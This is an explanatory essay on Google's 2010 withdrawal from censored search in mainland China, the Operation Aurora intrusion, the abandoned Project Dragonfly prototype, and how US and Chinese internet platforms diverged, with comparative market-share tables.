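# Google's 2010 exit from mainland China and the separation of US and Chinese technology

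## Why did Google stop censoring search in China in 2010?

On 12 January 2010 Google announced that hackers operating from China had broken into its systems, and that it would stop censoring google.cn, the search site it had run for mainland China since January 2006. On 22 March it began redirecting google.cn visitors to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. The Chinese government continued to filter what mainland users could reach on that site, and in 2014 it blocked almost all of Google's services. Google never returned to search on the mainland, although it later built and dropped a prototype called Project Dragonfly.

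Google said it left because of the hack and growing censorship. Critics suspected it also left because it was losing to Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of how China controlled search and what Google had agreed to in 2006.

### The firewall and the licence

China controls foreign and domestic websites by different means. For foreign sites it uses the Great Firewall, the technical and legal system that blocks or slows them for users on the mainland. Thompson (2006), in *Google's China Problem (and China's Google Problem)*, described how it worked at the time. Three main fibre-optic lines connected China to the rest of the internet, and the government required the companies running them to set up their border routers as filters. When someone in Beijing requested a page hosted in Chicago, the border router first checked the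 site against a blacklist. If the site wasn't listed, the router checked the page's address for forbidden words, such as "falun", for the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. If it found one, it blocked the request and the user saw an error message. The filter could also block only part of a site. From a Beijing internet café, Thompson could open the BBC's sports pages but not its news.

A sensitive query could also break a user's connection to a search engine. Zhu, Bronk and Wallach (2011) found this in *An Analysis of Chinese Search Engine Filtering* by running some 45,000 search terms through several engines. After a break, the firewall typically cut their computer off from the search engine for about 90 seconds.

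A company with servers in mainland China avoids the firewall but must censor itself, because the law requires it to remove forbidden material. This duty comes with the Internet Content Provider (ICP) licence, which a company needs to run a website there. Licence holders promised not to circulate anything that "damages the honor or interests of the state" or "infringes upon national customs and habits". Officials did not provide a full list of banned topics. According to Thompson, they met the largest firms every week to warn them of upcoming sensitive events, left them to guess what else was banned, and phoned with angry demands when they guessed wrong. Executives who feared prison most likely removed more than the rules required.

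### The bargain of 2006

Google began offering search in Chinese in September 2000 from servers outside China, and by the end of 2002 it had about a quarter of Chinese search traffic. On 3 September 2002 the Chinese government blocked it completely. The block ended two weeks later without explanation, but the service stayed slow and unreliable. In *Testimony of Google Inc*, Schrage (2006), Google's vice-president for public affairs, told two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives that Chinese users could not reach google.com about 10 per cent of the time, and that a Google page took more than seven times as long to load as one from Baidu. Baidu's share of the market rose from 2.5 per cent in 2003 to 46 per cent in 2005, while Google's fell below 30 per cent. Schrage blamed Google's decline mainly on the slowness, though he conceded that Baidu had improved its product and marketed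 it heavily.

Google could fix the delays only by putting servers inside China, which required an ICP licence. It obtained one in December 2005 and opened google.cn in late January 2006, setting itself three conditions. It would tell users whenever it had removed results. It would keep Gmail and its blogging service out of China, so that the police could not demand users' private data from it. (Yahoo had handed over the data of a journalist, Shi Tao, whom a court then sentenced to ten years in prison.) It would also keep running the uncensored Chinese version of google.com.

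Schrage defended google.cn by arguing that it would increase Chinese users' access to information despite the censorship. Google estimated that filtering would affect fewer than 2 per cent of Chinese queries, and expected to give users a faster and better search engine for the rest. Schrage admitted that self-censorship conflicted with Google's most basic values, and promised that the company would "not hesitate to reconsider" if google.cn failed to meet its aims.

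Since the government supplied no blacklist, Google's engineers made their own. They set up a computer inside China and programmed it to request foreign websites. When the firewall stopped a request, they assumed the site was forbidden and added it to the list of sites google.cn would omit. Human Rights Watch's 2006 report *How Multinational Internet Companies assist Government Censorship in China* also found that Google had compiled the list by testing which terms and addresses Chinese providers blocked. The method spared Google from negotiating with censors over individual sites, but it also copied the state's blocking decisions into Google's own product. The first page of google.cn results for "Falun Gong" listed only sites hostile to the movement.

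Human Rights Watch thought the notice about censorship on google.cn told users too little. Google told them only that results were incomplete because of Chinese law, whereas in France and Germany it stated how many results it had removed and linked to an explanation. However, in the organisation's tests, google.cn censored less than Baidu or the Chinese search engines of Microsoft and Yahoo.

Doubts inside Google surfaced within months. In June 2006, co-founder Sergey Brin told reporters that most of Google's users in China were still using google.com, and added that "perhaps now the principled approach makes more sense".

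### From the YouTube block to the January statement

In March 2009 China blocked YouTube, Google's video site, over footage of Chinese security forces beating Tibetans. Later that year, a dispute arose over Green Dam, filtering software that the government wanted on computers in China. David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, told James Fallows of *The Atlantic* that the pressure had grown since the 2008 Beijing Olympics. "We have had to censor more," he said, according to beSpacific's *Interview with Google's chief legal officer on China policy*. On 4 September 2009 Kai-Fu Lee, who had led Google China for four years, left to start a venture fund. Google detected the intrusion more than three months later, so his departure was not a response to it.

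Google found the intruders in mid-December. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), the statement of 12 January signed by Drummond, reported the theft of intellectual property from Google and similar attacks on "at least twenty other large companies". Google had evidence that a primary goal of the attackers was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They appeared to have reached only two accounts, where they saw only account details and subject lines. Separately, Google had discovered that outsiders, without breaching Google itself, were routinely reading the mail of dozens of people in the United States, China and Europe who campaigned for human rights in China. The outsiders had most likely tricked users into giving up passwords or planted malicious software on their computers.

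Drummond said Google was "no longer willing to continue censoring" google.cn and would discuss with the government whether it could legally run an unfiltered search engine in China.

Google went on censoring for almost ten weeks after its January statement, though some later accounts wrongly place the redirect to Hong Kong in January too. In *Google's gutsy move*, Powell (2010) describes searching from Shanghai on 13 January for Tibet, the Dalai Lama, Taiwan and Falun Gong, and getting only mainland sites that followed the official line. The firewall also kept Powell from opening Google's statement.

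### What the intruders took

The security company McAfee named the campaign Operation Aurora, after a word it found in the attackers' files. The attacks began in mid-2009 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer that had not yet been fixed. The intruders mainly looked for source code, and they got some of Google's. Adobe, Akamai, Juniper Networks and Rackspace confirmed that they had been targeted. The press reported that Yahoo, Symantec, Northrop Grumman, Morgan Stanley and Dow Chemical were also targets.

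Google was still investigating and notifying companies when it published its count of "at least twenty" victims. Within two days, *The Washington Post* reported at least 34, a figure that is consistent with Google's minimum and that later accounts have repeated. Both totals are hard to check because few companies ever confirmed an attack, and a company included in the count had not necessarily lost anything.

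Google wrote that the attack came from China, but it did not accuse the Chinese government. An interviewer for Marketplace's *Google reconsiders approach in China* (2010) pressed Drummond on this omission the next day. The evidence for state involvement is mostly technical. Investigators used internet addresses, domain names and features of the malware to tie the attack to a group that Symantec called Elderwood, which also attacked defence suppliers. iDefense Labs, a security firm, blamed "agents of the Chinese state or proxies thereof". HBGary, another firm, found that the code had Chinese-language origins but could not connect it with any government body. In a leaked cable, the US embassy in Beijing passed on a Chinese contact's claim that the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, had directed the intrusion. Some connection with the state seems likely, but the claim about the Politburo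 deserves much less confidence because it depends on one unnamed contact.

In May 2013, current and former US officials revealed that the intruders had also reached a database of court orders for surveillance of Gmail accounts. They were apparently trying to learn which Chinese agents in the United States were being watched, according to The Japan Times' *China tapped Google server secrets* (2013). Fox Business' *China Hackers Targeted Spy Info in Google Attack* noted that it was unclear how much the hackers had learned. If the officials were right, the intruders were after much more than dissidents' mail, and Google's January 2010 statement left out what may have been the most damaging part of the breach.

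### Hong Kong, the licence and the block of 2014

The talks with the government failed. In the March update to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), Drummond wrote that officials had been "crystal clear" that self-censorship was "a non-negotiable legal requirement". On 22 March Google stopped censoring Search, News and Images on google.cn and redirected visitors to google.com.hk, which offered uncensored results in the simplified characters that mainland readers use. Hong Kong had its own courts and most mainland laws did not apply there, so Google could describe the arrangement as "entirely legal".

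Google's move to Hong Kong ended its self-censorship, but China's firewall again filtered searches by its mainland users. China immediately blocked some of the results from Hong Kong, according to the Foreign Policy Association's *Google search is out of China*. On 30 March, searches from the mainland failed completely for about a day, and journalists in China disagreed over whether the authorities had intended it.

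Google moved its search service out of mainland China but kept its research and development staff there. It also kept a sales force, whose size would depend on how well mainland users could reach the Hong Kong site. In a part of the interview that Loewenstein reproduced, Drummond told Fallows that the change was "not really a 'shutdown'" of Google's operations in China.

Google's ICP licence came up for renewal at the end of June, and officials threatened to revoke it over the redirect. Drummond explained in Index on Censorship's *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010) that without a licence, Google "would effectively go dark in China". Google partly gave way by replacing the automatic redirect with a landing page, where users had to click a link to reach the Hong Kong site. The government renewed the licence in July. In a teaching case on the negotiations, the Kellogg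 School of Management (2011) treated the renewal as a way for the government to save face, since officials knew that Google was still sending Chinese searches to Hong Kong.

For about four years after Google closed its censored search engine, people on the mainland could use the uncensored one, with interruptions. For part of that time, Google warned them when they typed a word that would trigger the censors. It withdrew the warning in early December 2012 and deleted the help page that explained it. GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, first reported this on 4 January 2013 and discussed Google's possible reasons in a follow-up article, *The Real Reasons Behind Google's China Censorship Kowtow*. On 27 May 2014, a week before the twenty-fifth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings, the authorities blocked search, Gmail and most other Google services. The block stayed in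 place apart from a few hours in July.

### Google's share of the market

Whether Google was failing in China before it left depends on the measure used. China Economic Review's *Google's share of China search revenue in decline* and *Google loses out in Chinese search engine market* (2010) report shares of search revenue measured by Analysys International, a Beijing research firm. Shine's *Google loses market share to Baidu* cites a similar market share from a competing firm, iResearch. But iResearch also counted searches, and Google's share of those was far lower, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Baidu widens search market share over Google, Bing and Yahoo in 2009* (2010). The gap between measures is even wider for 2013. Search Engine Watch's *Google's search market share in China falls to just 3* (2013) reports a share of page views, while China Internet Watch's *Search engine market update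 Q3 2013* and *China search engine market update Q4 2013* report shares of revenue.

| Period | Measure | Google | Baidu | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Searches (iResearch) | 18.9% | 76% | Tech Wire Asia |
| Q4 2009 | Revenue (Analysys) | 35.6% | 58.4% | China Economic Review |
| Q4 2009 | Market share, basis not stated (iResearch) | 32.8% | 64.8% | Shine |
| Q1 2010 | Revenue (Analysys) | 30.9% | 64% | China Economic Review |
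| Q2 2010 | Revenue (Analysys) | 24.2% | 70% | *Google loses out in Chinese search engine market* |
| June 2013 | Page views | 2.13% | 69% | Search Engine Watch |
| Q3 2013 | Revenue | 12.2% | 76.9% | China Internet Watch |
| Q4 2013 | Revenue | 11.8% | 76.6% | China Internet Watch |

Other figures from around the exit range from about 29 to 36 per cent. A popular comparison shows Google's share falling from 36.2 per cent in August 2009 to 1.7 per cent in November 2013. It probably mixes two measures, since 36.2 fits the revenue figures and 1.7 fits the page views. Mainland use of Google did shrink to almost nothing, but its revenue held up better because Chinese companies kept buying Google advertisements to reach customers abroad, which didn't depend on searches in China.

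### Weighing the motives

Baidu accused Google of leaving for financial reasons, and the suspicion had some basis. Google had lost ground during 2009 by the count of searches, and weeks before the announcement The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google struggles for market share in China* reported that "In China, Google means underdog". By revenue, however, Google was close to its peak. A witness before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2010) put its share at 15 per cent in mid-2006 and more than a third by the end of 2009. Powell called it "preposterous" to think that Google could simply move on from the country with the most internet users in the world, where it had also made deals to sell its Android phone software. A company thinking only of profit could have scaled back quietly, without putting its advertising and Android businesses at risk by accusing its hosts in public.

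Chinese officials complained that Google had offered no evidence for its accusation, and Wang Chen of the State Council Information Office defended internet controls as necessary for state security. Official commentary presented the affair as part of a US government strategy. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, responded to the exit by predicting a "cleaner and more peaceful" cyberspace, as quoted in Fortune's *What Google in China shows* (2010). These replies concern China's right to censor and the identity of the hackers, and do little to explain why Google left when it did.

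The best evidence that the intrusion prompted Google's decision is the timing. *Google rules* (MacKinnon, 2010) includes two exchanges with Drummond, the earlier on 15 December 2009, while the attack was under way. Drummond defended Google's presence in China that day, saying "practically speaking it is a better course to try to navigate it". By then, China had blocked YouTube nine months earlier, the Green Dam dispute was over, and Baidu was far ahead. Google reversed its position four weeks later. Apart from a Chinese court sentencing the dissident Liu Xiaobo to eleven years in prison in late December, the main change in those weeks was what Google knew about the intrusion.

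In the later exchange, MacKinnon asked Drummond to put percentages on the hack, the censorship and the commercial considerations, but he gave none. He listed Green Dam, YouTube and the surveillance alongside the attacks, and said that Google had just had its "most successful quarter ever in China", though revenues there were "not material" to the company. The strong quarter counts against the idea that Google left because it was failing in China. But because its revenues there were small relative to the whole company, acting on principle cost Google far less than it would have in a larger market.

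The hack led Google to stop filtering search results because it targeted activists' email. Google had kept Gmail out of China so that it would never have to betray dissidents to the police, and now someone had tried to get into their mail anyway. One of the safeguards that had made censoring search tolerable to Google's executives in 2006 no longer seemed to work. A hack was not in itself a reason to stop filtering, since the other companies on the list did not respond by defying Chinese law, and Microsoft kept its censored search engine in China.

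Google's leaders still disagreed about leaving after the attacks. Brin told The Wall Street Journal (2010) that the attacks were the "straw that broke the camel's back" and that he saw "earmarks of totalitarianism" in some Chinese policies. Eric Schmidt, the chief executive, wanted to stay and press Google's principles from inside China. *Did the China decision mark the beginning of the end* (Weintraub, 2011) relays the journalist Ken Auletta's account that Larry Page, the other founder, sided with Brin, and that losing the argument contributed to Schmidt's decision to step down a year later. Brin had voiced the case for leaving as early as June 2006. Tightening censorship had strengthened that case, and Google's small Chinese revenues made leaving affordable, but Brin needed the attacks to win the argument.

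## Why did Google build a second censored search engine, and why did it drop it?

Google began planning a new censored search engine for China in 2016, six years after it gave up google.cn. Sundar Pichai had become chief executive in October 2015 and wanted Google to serve Chinese users. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Google in China* traces this interest to about 2013, when Pichai ran Android. A former product manager remembered Pichai interrupting a presentation because its figures left out China. "It doesn't make sense not to think about it," Pichai said. By 2018 China had more than 750 million internet users. Google executives argued in private that to keep growing worldwide, the company had to work with governments that did not share its values.

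Brin had led the case for leaving in 2010, and his view of the plan is less clear. He told staff in August 2018 that he had known nothing about Dragonfly until the press exposed it. But according to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018), Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, had told the project's engineers that Brin wanted to return and had told senior Chinese officials so. Two people on the project suspected Beaumont of misrepresenting Brin to reassure them. Once the project was public, Brin joined Pichai in playing it down.

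### Returning by other routes

Google had already tried to re-enter China with other products. Managers hoped to open the Android app store there, in a project known internally as Sidewinder. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that officials neither approved nor rejected the proposal. When Google applied for a licence to map China's roads, an official agreed on condition that it avoid politically sensitive areas, then refused to say where they were. Google did release some smaller products in China, including a translation app in 2017 and a file manager and a drawing game in 2018. In June 2018 it also invested $550 million in JD.com, a Chinese online retailer.

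Artificial intelligence gave Google another way to rebuild its relations in China. In May 2017 it took part in the Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, where AlphaGo, a program from its DeepMind unit, played three games of Go against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. In December it announced the Google AI China Center, a basic research team in Beijing, at a developer event in Shanghai. Google mainly wanted access to Chinese researchers. Li (2017) noted in *Opening the Google AI China Center* that Chinese authors had contributed 43 per cent of the content of the top 100 AI journals in 2015. In an update to the announcement, Google wrote that it had disbanded the "small" centre two years after the launch and that it does no AI research in China.

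### What Google built

The public learned of Dragonfly on 1 August 2018, when The Intercept (2018) reported on it using leaked documents. Google had built an Android app that would detect websites blocked by the Great Firewall, such as the BBC and Wikipedia, and remove them from the first page of results. The app would show no results for some blacklisted words and phrases. The same blacklists would apply to image search, spelling correction and suggested searches. Google planned to run the app through a joint venture with another company, presumably Chinese.

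Employees found more details in Google's source code. Jack Poulson, a research scientist who resigned over the project, wrote in The Intercept that one blacklist included "human rights" and "Nobel prize". The code also linked searches to users' phone numbers and limited air quality information to data from an unnamed source in Beijing.

Engineers built the list of banned sites using 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google had bought in 2008. The site sent its visitors' searches to Baidu, but Google had access to the queries. The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) reports that the engineers took sample queries, looked at the websites Google would return, and used a tool called BeaconTower to check whether the firewall blocked each one. This produced a list of thousands of sites. Google had also copied the firewall's decisions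 for google.cn, but the 265.com queries let Dragonfly's engineers concentrate on what people in China were searching for.

| Feature | google.cn, 2006–2010 | Dragonfly prototype | Evidence about Dragonfly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Website | Android and iOS app | Leaked documents and project staff |
| Blocked websites | Removed, with a notice | Removed, with a notice | Leaked documents |
| Most sensitive searches | Results that followed the official line | No results | Leaked documents |
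| Identity of the user | No phone number required | Searches linked to a phone number | Source code seen by employees |
| User data | On servers outside China | In a Chinese partner's data centres | Staff at a meeting in February 2017 |
| Uncensored alternative from Google | Chinese version of google.com, often slow | None without evading the firewall | Google's services blocked since 2014 |

The leaked Dragonfly documents included a notice that "some results may have been removed due to statutory requirements", although some accounts state that Dragonfly would not have told users about removed results. In *Senators Hawley, Cotton, and Rubio Demand Answers on Google’s Relationship with Huawei*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, the three senators called it "even more clandestine" than google.cn. But google.cn had not always been open about its censorship. Vijay Boyapati, a former Google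 engineer, told Bloomberg Businessweek that Google's news service there removed articles without any notice.

The greater change from google.cn was in surveillance. Google had kept Gmail out of China to avoid holding private data there, but Dragonfly would have created a new store of it, with each person's searches tied to a phone number. Google may have had little choice about this, because a Chinese cybersecurity law that took effect in 2017 required companies to store Chinese customers' data in the country and to register users by real name and mobile number.

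### What Google confirmed and what it disputed

Two weeks after the leak, Pichai acknowledged the project to staff but called it "exploratory". In December 2018, he told the House Judiciary Committee that more than 100 developers had worked on it and said, "Right now, there are no plans to launch a search engine in China" (Fortune, 2018).

In July 2018 Google's search chief, Ben Gomes, told engineers on the project to have the app ready to be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed". The target was to launch between January and April 2019. Yet in a letter to six senators obtained by The Intercept (2018), Pichai wrote that it "remains unclear" whether Google "would or could" release a search service in China. This was true in that Google still needed Beijing's permission, but giving engineers a launch window went beyond exploring the idea.

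Google also disputed the claim that it had shut out its privacy staff. The claim came from Yonatan Zunger, the engineer in charge of Dragonfly's privacy review in early 2017, and three people who still worked at Google and spoke anonymously to The Intercept. The report by Zunger's team concluded that in China, Google would find it difficult or impossible to resist government requests for data, or even to tell people how their data might be used. Zunger expected to present the report to Pichai and other leaders, but they met in late June 2017 without notifying him or the security team.

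Google (2018) replied that it had consulted "many privacy and security engineers" and that the project had never reached the final privacy review required for a launch. Heather Adkins, a director of security and privacy at Google, wrote that she "saw no sidelining whatsoever", according to MacSurfer's *Google excluded privacy team from Dragonfly China project, report says*. Google could have consulted privacy engineers and still kept some of them out of the meetings where executives made decisions. Zunger's account of the June meeting deserves more weight than Google's general assurance because it is specific and first-hand, and Google's statement did not address that meeting.

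### The arguments inside Google

Pichai's main defence was that Google would not have to censor "well over 99 percent" of queries, nearly the same argument Google had used to defend google.cn in 2006. He also argued that Google would give better medical information than Baidu. At a conference in October 2018, he described the choice for Chinese users as one between "fake cancer treatments" and "valuable information", alluding to a young cancer patient who died after a Baidu search advertisement gave misleading information about an experimental treatment.

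Some employees supported the project. Three from China said anonymously that Baidu needed a competitor, and others pointed out that American companies already in China had made similar compromises. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, told Poulson that the app would censor only a small number of queries, and compared Chinese surveillance to the secret warrants that US courts issue against suspected foreign spies.

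The medical argument is the strongest of these, because it concerns searches that the censors would mostly have left alone and a harm that Chinese users had suffered. The percentage is much weaker evidence. Most people rarely search for banned subjects, so a search engine could hide all of them and still answer nearly all queries. The figure also does not account for surveillance, since Dragonfly would have tied even permitted searches to phone numbers. If the air quality code had gone into use, the app would have restricted the kind of health information that Pichai said Google would improve.

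Poulson submitted a resignation letter on 21 August 2018, objecting that Google would not state its ethical limits. About 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more openness and a say in ethical reviews, although MacSurfer put the number at roughly 1,000. Amnesty International and other human rights groups called on Google to drop Dragonfly. In November, Google employees joined Amnesty's campaign with a public letter (Google employees, 2018). They wrote that "our opposition to Dragonfly is not about China" and that they objected to technology that helps the powerful oppress the vulnerable anywhere.

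Two other critics had once supported google.cn and accepted the argument that Pichai was now reviving. Brandon Downey, a former Google engineer who had contributed code to google.cn, recalled in Bloomberg Businessweek the belief that technology would help people change their governments. "We tried that experiment, and it didn't work," he said. In 2006 the activist Xiao Qiang had advised Brin that a censored Google was "better than not being there". By 2018 Xiao wanted Google to stay out, because any company operating in China would become part of "digital totalitarianism".

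### Pressure from Washington

Politicians in both US parties attacked the project. Mark Warner, a Democrat, was one of six senators who wrote to Google in August 2018. He planned to question Pichai at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing in September, but Pichai refused to appear, as The Intercept (2018) reported. In October Vice President Mike Pence called on Google to "immediately end development of the Dragonfly app". Kevin McCarthy, a Republican, opened the December hearing by warning that a censored search engine would strengthen China's "system of surveillance and repression".

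Some critics also accused Google of helping China while refusing to help the US military. In 2018, Google had promised not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. According to BuzzFeed News' *A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has "Terminated"...*, more than 4,000 employees had petitioned against the contract and a dozen engineers had resigned. General Joseph Dunford, the top US military officer, called it "inexplicable" that Google would invest in China while turning down further work with the Pentagon. Hawley's *Letter to Sundar Pichai, Chief Executive Officer of Google* took up the complaint in March 2019. That July, after the investor Peter Thiel accused Google of being infiltrated by Chinese agents, President Trump said he would "take a look" at investigating the company for treason, The Independent reported.

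Dunford argued that companies doing business in China must accept a Communist Party cell, through which their intellectual property would reach the Chinese military. In making this general argument, he did not identify any Google technology that had reached the military. The Beijing centre planned to publish its research, so China could read it without spying, though the centre could still have trained researchers who later worked for Chinese companies. The charge of favouring China fits Google's executives better than its staff, because employees had protested against both Maven and Dragonfly on similar grounds.

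### How the project ended

In August 2018 Google's privacy team learned from press reports that Dragonfly's engineers had been using search data from 265.com. Google's rules required the team to review such use. After the team confronted the executives in charge, Google told the engineers to stop using the data. They switched to Chinese-language searches from countries such as the United States and Malaysia, which were a poor guide to what people on the mainland wanted. By December Google had moved several groups of engineers to other work, and The Intercept reported that the dispute had "effectively" ended the project. Google would neither confirm nor deny this, according to MeriTalk.

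Some employees doubted that work had stopped. The Intercept (2019) reported that they monitored the project's code and counted about 500 changes in December and more than 400 in January and February together. Google's budget still assigned about 100 people to the project. Google called the suggestion that work was continuing "wholly inaccurate speculation", as quoted by TechSpot (2019). The figures are consistent with a project that was winding down. One source said the monthly count had ranged from about 150 to 500 since August 2017, so activity fell from the top of that range in December to the lower part in the new year. Managers had also told the engineers to finish their current tasks before moving off the project.

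At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 July 2019, Senator Josh Hawley asked Karan Bhatia, Google's vice-president for government affairs and public policy, whether Google had abandoned Dragonfly. Bhatia answered, "Yes, we have terminated that," according to the transcript in *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019), from Hawley's office. He did not rule out another attempt. The Washington Examiner's *Google shut down Chinese censorship project* reported him saying that Google had "no current plans" to enter the Chinese search market and would reconsider only "in consultation with key stakeholders".

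The leak and the protests probably ended Dragonfly, but the project was already in trouble. In a message to the team in December 2018, Caesar Sengupta, one of its leaders, recalled a staff meeting that July: "we did not feel we could make much progress right now". The public and most of Google's employees did not yet know about the project. The obstacle then was that the Chinese government had not approved the app.

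### Would Beijing have let Google in?

Google had shown the app to Chinese officials, and in December 2017 Pichai had met Wang Huning, a senior Communist Party leader. In July 2018, Beaumont told the team that, apart from the trade dispute with the United States, there was "a positive consensus across government entities" for letting Google return. But he had an interest in keeping the team confident, and some members already doubted what he had told them about Brin.

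Other evidence suggests that the Chinese government might not have let Google return. A person familiar with the talks told *The New York Times* that they "were not going well", according to *Why Google's Rumored Return to China's Censored Screens Isn't a Game-Changer* (Campbell, 2018). Baidu handled more than 80 per cent of Chinese searches, so the government did not need Google's search engine, and it was promoting Chinese companies in strategic industries. Facebook's experience that summer was also discouraging. A government database showed that it had won approval for a $30 million subsidiary in Hangzhou, but the entry disappeared within hours.

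Mark Natkin, a technology consultant in Beijing, told Campbell that how much room Chinese officials make for foreign companies usually depends on "what they can do for China". Google could offer competition for Baidu and expertise in AI, but it could supply much of that expertise without a search engine. Officials could also gain from keeping Google hopeful, since it was bringing investment and research to China while it waited. They had not answered its app store proposal and would most likely have treated Dragonfly the same way, at least until the trade war eased.

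## Did Google's exit divide the two internets, and what did it cost China?

The US and Chinese internets were already dividing when Google left China in 2010, and Google was partly responding to that division. China had blocked YouTube, Twitter and Facebook in 2009, and Google named those blocks among its reasons when it stopped censoring google.cn in March 2010. The word "Chinternet" can suggest that the exit caused the split because it spread after Google left, as Taneja and Wu noted in *Does the Great Firewall really isolate the Chinese?* (2013). Google's departure may still have harmed people in China who relied on it, and several groups of researchers have tried to measure how much.

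### Why American platforms lost China

Within weeks of Google's announcement, the political scientist Minxin Pei (2010) argued in *The Real Lessons from the Google-China Spat* that the Chinese government treats business as politics. In his account, the Communist Party welcomed foreign investors after the Cultural Revolution because it needed their money and expertise, and because private Chinese capitalists might have supported challenges to its rule. But it never let foreigners gain a significant presence in sectors it considered strategic, and it guarded the media most closely. Pei wrote that Google had committed a "double offense" because its search engine threatened the Party's control of information and the company could have deprived China of a national champion, Baidu. Baidu was also private, but Pei thought the Party could control it more easily.

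The timing of China's blocks on other American sites supports the political half of this argument. China blocked YouTube over footage from Tibet, Twitter two days before the twentieth anniversary of the Tiananmen killings, and Facebook after deadly riots in Xinjiang. The evidence that officials meant to protect Baidu is weaker. Officials let google.cn operate for four years while its share of search revenue grew, and they renewed Google's licence even after the public quarrel. Blocking can protect local companies even when that isn't its purpose. In 2020 testimony, the think tank ITIF called Chinese censorship a "non-tariff barrier" that had hurt leading American firms.

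Other American companies failed in China without being blocked. eBay bought EachNet, the leading Chinese auction site, in 2003. That year the Chinese company Alibaba opened a rival, Taobao, which charged sellers nothing and let buyers chat with them. eBay kept its fees and moved EachNet onto its global system, which made the site slower. In late 2006 it gave up and put the business into a joint venture controlled by a Chinese partner. Uber spent about $1 billion a year on its Chinese ride-hailing service before selling it to its local rival Didi in August 2016. The state had some influence on the sale. China's sovereign wealth fund had invested in Didi, and days before the sale the government announced a ban on fares below cost, which threatened the subsidies that both companies used to attract riders.

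Competition explains much of what happened in shopping and transport, where the censors had less at stake. It cannot explain what happened to Twitter, because Weibo, the Chinese service that replaced it, opened about two months after China blocked Twitter. Search is a mixed case, because Baidu improved its product but also overtook Google during years when the firewall made Google slow.

Taneja and Wu tested a different idea, that most Chinese users would have chosen Chinese websites anyway. They used June 2012 audience data for 973 of the world's most visited sites. For each pair of sites, they compared the number of people who visited both with the number expected by chance. If 10 per cent of internet users visit one site and 50 per cent visit another, about 5 per cent should visit both by chance. A higher figure means the two sites tend to attract the same people.

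Nearly all the sites fell into 18 clusters, mostly by language and region. The Chinese cluster of 194 sites was about as isolated as the Japanese one and less isolated than the Korean, Turkish and Italian ones. Japan and Italy have nothing like the Great Firewall, so language and local interests can separate audiences without a firewall. Taneja and Wu also noted that mainland readers stayed with two local encyclopedias, Hudong and Baidu Baike, after China unblocked Chinese-language Wikipedia in 2008.

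Both local encyclopedias, however, had developed while Wikipedia was unavailable, so we cannot use data from 2012 to separate what Chinese users originally preferred from habits they formed behind the firewall. Taneja and Wu accepted much of this, writing that the firewall protects domestic companies like a trade barrier and keeps people from learning about foreign alternatives. In a survey they cited, 89 per cent of Chinese users believed they had access to all the information on the internet, slightly more than the world average. The Chinese cluster may also look less isolated than mainland users were, because the data included Chinese people abroad who visited both mainland and foreign sites.

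Language would probably have kept most Chinese traffic on Chinese sites even without a firewall. But language would not have reduced the mainland audience of Facebook or YouTube to the few people who evade the censors. The blocks did that, and China imposed them before Google left.

### From blocking to doctrine

China had usually blocked foreign sites without explanation. In June 2010, less than three months after Google redirected its users to Hong Kong, the State Council Information Office published a white paper declaring that the internet within China's borders falls under Chinese sovereignty. The dispute with Google may have influenced the wording, though the government had exercised the same power for years.

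Under Xi Jinping, who became Party leader in 2012, this claim developed into cyber sovereignty, the doctrine that each state has the right to control the internet within its borders. At a conference in Wuzhen in December 2015, Xi presented it as a principle for all countries and called on them to respect one another's choices about how to develop and regulate the internet. China's cybersecurity law, which took effect in 2017, lists protecting cyberspace sovereignty among its purposes.

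The doctrine of cyber sovereignty came too late to have caused the blocks of 2009, but it made them harder to reverse. Before then, a company blocked over one video or riot could hope to regain access when the crisis passed. The doctrine made control of foreign platforms a permanent right of the state, so a company could negotiate only over how it would comply.

### Microsoft stayed

Microsoft complied with Chinese censorship and invested in start-up incubators alongside the government. In 2010 its co-founder, Bill Gates, and its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, suggested that Google was overreacting, according to *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. But corporate filings show that at least 15 of Microsoft's Chinese branch offices and joint ventures closed in the five years to August 2026, and five people at the company described a strategy of retreat.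 A 2024 figure from Microsoft put China's share of its revenue at 1.5 per cent. In 2023 the company considered leaving China because some executives thought the political risk was too great for so small a return.

Microsoft obeyed China's censors, but that did not ease fears of spying, which caused much of its trouble there. Chinese officials grew suspicious of Western software after revelations that US companies had helped Washington spy on foreign governments. Satya Nadella, Ballmer's successor, personally negotiated a special edition of Windows 10 for Chinese government offices, but it sold less well than Microsoft had hoped. In 2017 the government introduced purchasing guidelines for "safe and reliable" products, and Microsoft says the government has not accepted any foreign operating system as meeting them. Reuters checked six government purchasing guides issued between December 2023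 and May 2026. Five did not recommend Microsoft, and the sixth listed the special edition of Windows with extra conditions. US export controls also held back Microsoft's AI and cloud businesses in China.

Microsoft remains in China partly because it earns money from Chinese companies that operate abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for example, needs Western technology to run its overseas business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft China is now 1.5% of revenue, and 15 offices gone*, identified Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as the product that keeps the company there. Microsoft also wants access to Chinese engineers.

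Microsoft's search engine, Bing, is a closer comparison with Google. StatCounter, a web traffic firm, put Bing's share of Chinese search at 16 per cent in November 2025, and at 33 per cent on desktop computers, according to the marketing agency The Egg. StatCounter had put the overall share at nearly 38 per cent the previous December, and such a large swing makes the exact figures doubtful. But Bing clearly kept an audience on the mainland after Google lost almost all of its own.

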